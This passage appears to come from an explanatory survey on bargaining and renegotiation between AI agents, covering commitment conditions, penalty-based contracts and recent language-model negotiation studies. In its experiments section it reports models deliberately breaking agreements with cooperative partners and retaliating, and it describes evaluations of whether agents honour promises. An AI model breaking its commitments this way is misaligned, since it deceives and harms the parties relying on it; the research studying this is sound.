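A player who expects a clash to be cheap may be more willing to risk one. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a one-in-five chance that player 2's program will give way. Without renegotiation, insisting on slot 1 is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to player 1, while accepting slot 2 is worth 1. Player 1 accepts slot 2, and player 2 gets 3. If a clash would lead to slot 3, insisting is worth

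0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4,

so player 1 insists. If player 2 insists too, it ends up with 1. Player 2 would have been better off if player 1 had never expected it to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and concludes that agents will agree to renegotiate only if renegotiation does not encourage higher demands. The first candidate condition, participation independence, requires an agent to make the same demand as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the renegotiation scheme. The second, foreknowledge independence, requires it to make the same demand as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. For example, an agent might demand 60 per cent of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that the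 other side would not take part, leaving it no fallback. This agent meets the first condition but not the second.

When both players submit their programs at once, the basic renegotiation programs automatically meet the first condition, because neither player can adjust its demand to the other's choice. But the players can still adjust to what they expect, as player 1 does in the example. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider the second condition important, though the exact argument for it is less clear. In the example, player 1's expectations hurt player 2 even though player 1 cannot respond to player 2's actual program, which is one reason to take the second condition seriously.

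*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, drops the assumption that the agents commit simultaneously. Before bargaining begins, each agent can commit to part of a strategy, such as never accepting less than half, and leave the rest open until it knows more. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments. An agent might close a channel to show that the other cannot influence it by committing first. But the other agent might do the same, and both could then commit to incompatible demands.

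One of the essay's examples is software that separates an agent's original demand from a "conditional renegotiation wrapper," which looks for an improvement if the agents' demands clash. If an agent fixed its demand first and added the wrapper afterwards, others might worry less that having a fallback had led it to demand more. But they would still have to believe that it had not planned to add the wrapper all along. The model gives no way to tell whether they should, because it assumes that every commitment is fully credible. It also leaves out private information and reputation, and it does not predict that the agents will reach an equilibrium. So far, it mainly shows how much the order in which agents commit and learn matters.

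### Contracts with a price for leaving

Automated negotiators may do better with a contract designed to be easy to leave. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose letting each party cancel at any time by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. The parties do not have to list the events that would justify leaving or prove that one has happened. Raising the penalties far enough turns an almost optional contract into a fully binding one.

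In their main example, a buyer and a supplier can sign a contract now or wait for offers from others. The buyer's alternative price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so it averages 50. The supplier's alternative offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110, so it averages 55. No fully binding price suits both, because the buyer will not pay more than 50 and the supplier will not accept less than 55.

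Suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 if the buyer leaves and 20 if the supplier does. The supplier has to decide first, and neither knows the other's alternative. The buyer leaves if it finds a price below 22.5. The supplier leaves if it gets an offer above about 87.

| | No contract | Contract with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's expected cost | 50 | 45.8 |
| Supplier's expected income | 55 | 61.7 |

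Both parties gain because each keeps the other as a reasonable option but can still leave for an exceptionally good offer. The party that leaves pays the penalty to the one left behind, which has no reason to waive it without getting something in return.

However, the parties do not always leave when they should. An offer of 75 would more than cover the supplier's penalty, but the supplier stays, because there is a 22.5 per cent chance that the buyer will leave and pay it 30. Suppose the supplier has an offer of 80 and the buyer has found a price of 40. Both would be better off without the contract, yet neither leaves. They could solve this by renegotiating to cancel without penalties. But each would first have to find out about the other's offer, and a party that hopes to collect a penalty has a reason not to disclose its own.

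### Experiments with language models

Few experiments test whether AI agents renegotiate in ways that weaken their commitments. Researchers have studied contracts between language models for several years, but the clearest results concern reneging rather than renegotiation. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, cites early work from 2023 and 2024 on the prisoner's dilemma and contributions to public goods.

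*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) has language models act as customers and suppliers who make agreements in ordinary English. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than a benchmark agent designed for the task, but they did so by breaking agreements with a cooperative customer in up to 42 per cent of games. The models kept breaking agreements even when the terms became much easier to meet. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, 93.6 per cent of the customers' breaches appeared deliberate, compared with 55.6 per cent of the suppliers'. The agents retaliated in at least 89.5 per cent of the relevant games. This suggests that they would benefit from a program that stopped each of them from reneging. It does not show whether they would also agree to drop a punishment that hurt them both.

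Researchers also have to decide what counts as breaking an agreement. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between AI agents, counts an agreement as abandoned if an agent makes a specific public commitment and then acts differently without openly revising, retracting or renegotiating it. An agent that says it will probably stay away from gold and then takes gold has abandoned its commitment, unless it first announces that it has changed its mind. The announcement is enough even if the partner objects. This is a sensible measure of whether agents communicate honestly, but it does not separate renegotiation, which requires the partner's consent, from reneging.

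*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) focuses on consent. In its scenario, an AI agent in a busy workplace chat has promised someone to take a certain action when a certain event occurs. Before the event, the agent receives a message suggesting that the promise no longer applies. The message may say this directly, imply it, or relay what someone else supposedly said. The person who received the promise may confirm that it still stands, release the agent, or let someone else decide. The event occurs either soon afterwards or after 20 further steps of unrelated work. An agent that lets any colleague cancel a promise gives the recipient little protection, even if it never breaks a promise on its own initiative.

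*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares contracts that agents write themselves, in forms ranging from natural language to computer code, and examines how well they support cooperation, especially between agents in unequal positions. Writing a contract in code can reduce disputes over its meaning, but does not by itself prevent the agents from agreeing to replace it.

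*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) is the most direct test, and it concerns hold-up. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play both buyer and seller, with instructions to maximise the profit of the person or company they represent. The seller can adapt to the buyer's needs at a cost, and in some games the two can first sign an option contract that remains open to renegotiation. In one part of the study, the researchers continue the same buyer's conversation in two ways, telling the buyer in one version that the seller has adapted and in the other that the seller has not. They also put the same requests to new buyers with no earlier conversation. They can then separate the effect of having signed a contract from that of the incentives, as Bartling and Schmidt did with human subjects.

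The agents play only once, so the experiment cannot test the repeated-game punishments that are most vulnerable to renegotiation. Most outcomes were also identical in every game played under the same conditions, so repeating a game with the same model and instructions adds much less information than repeating it with another person would. A different model, or the same model with a slightly different prompt, might behave quite differently.
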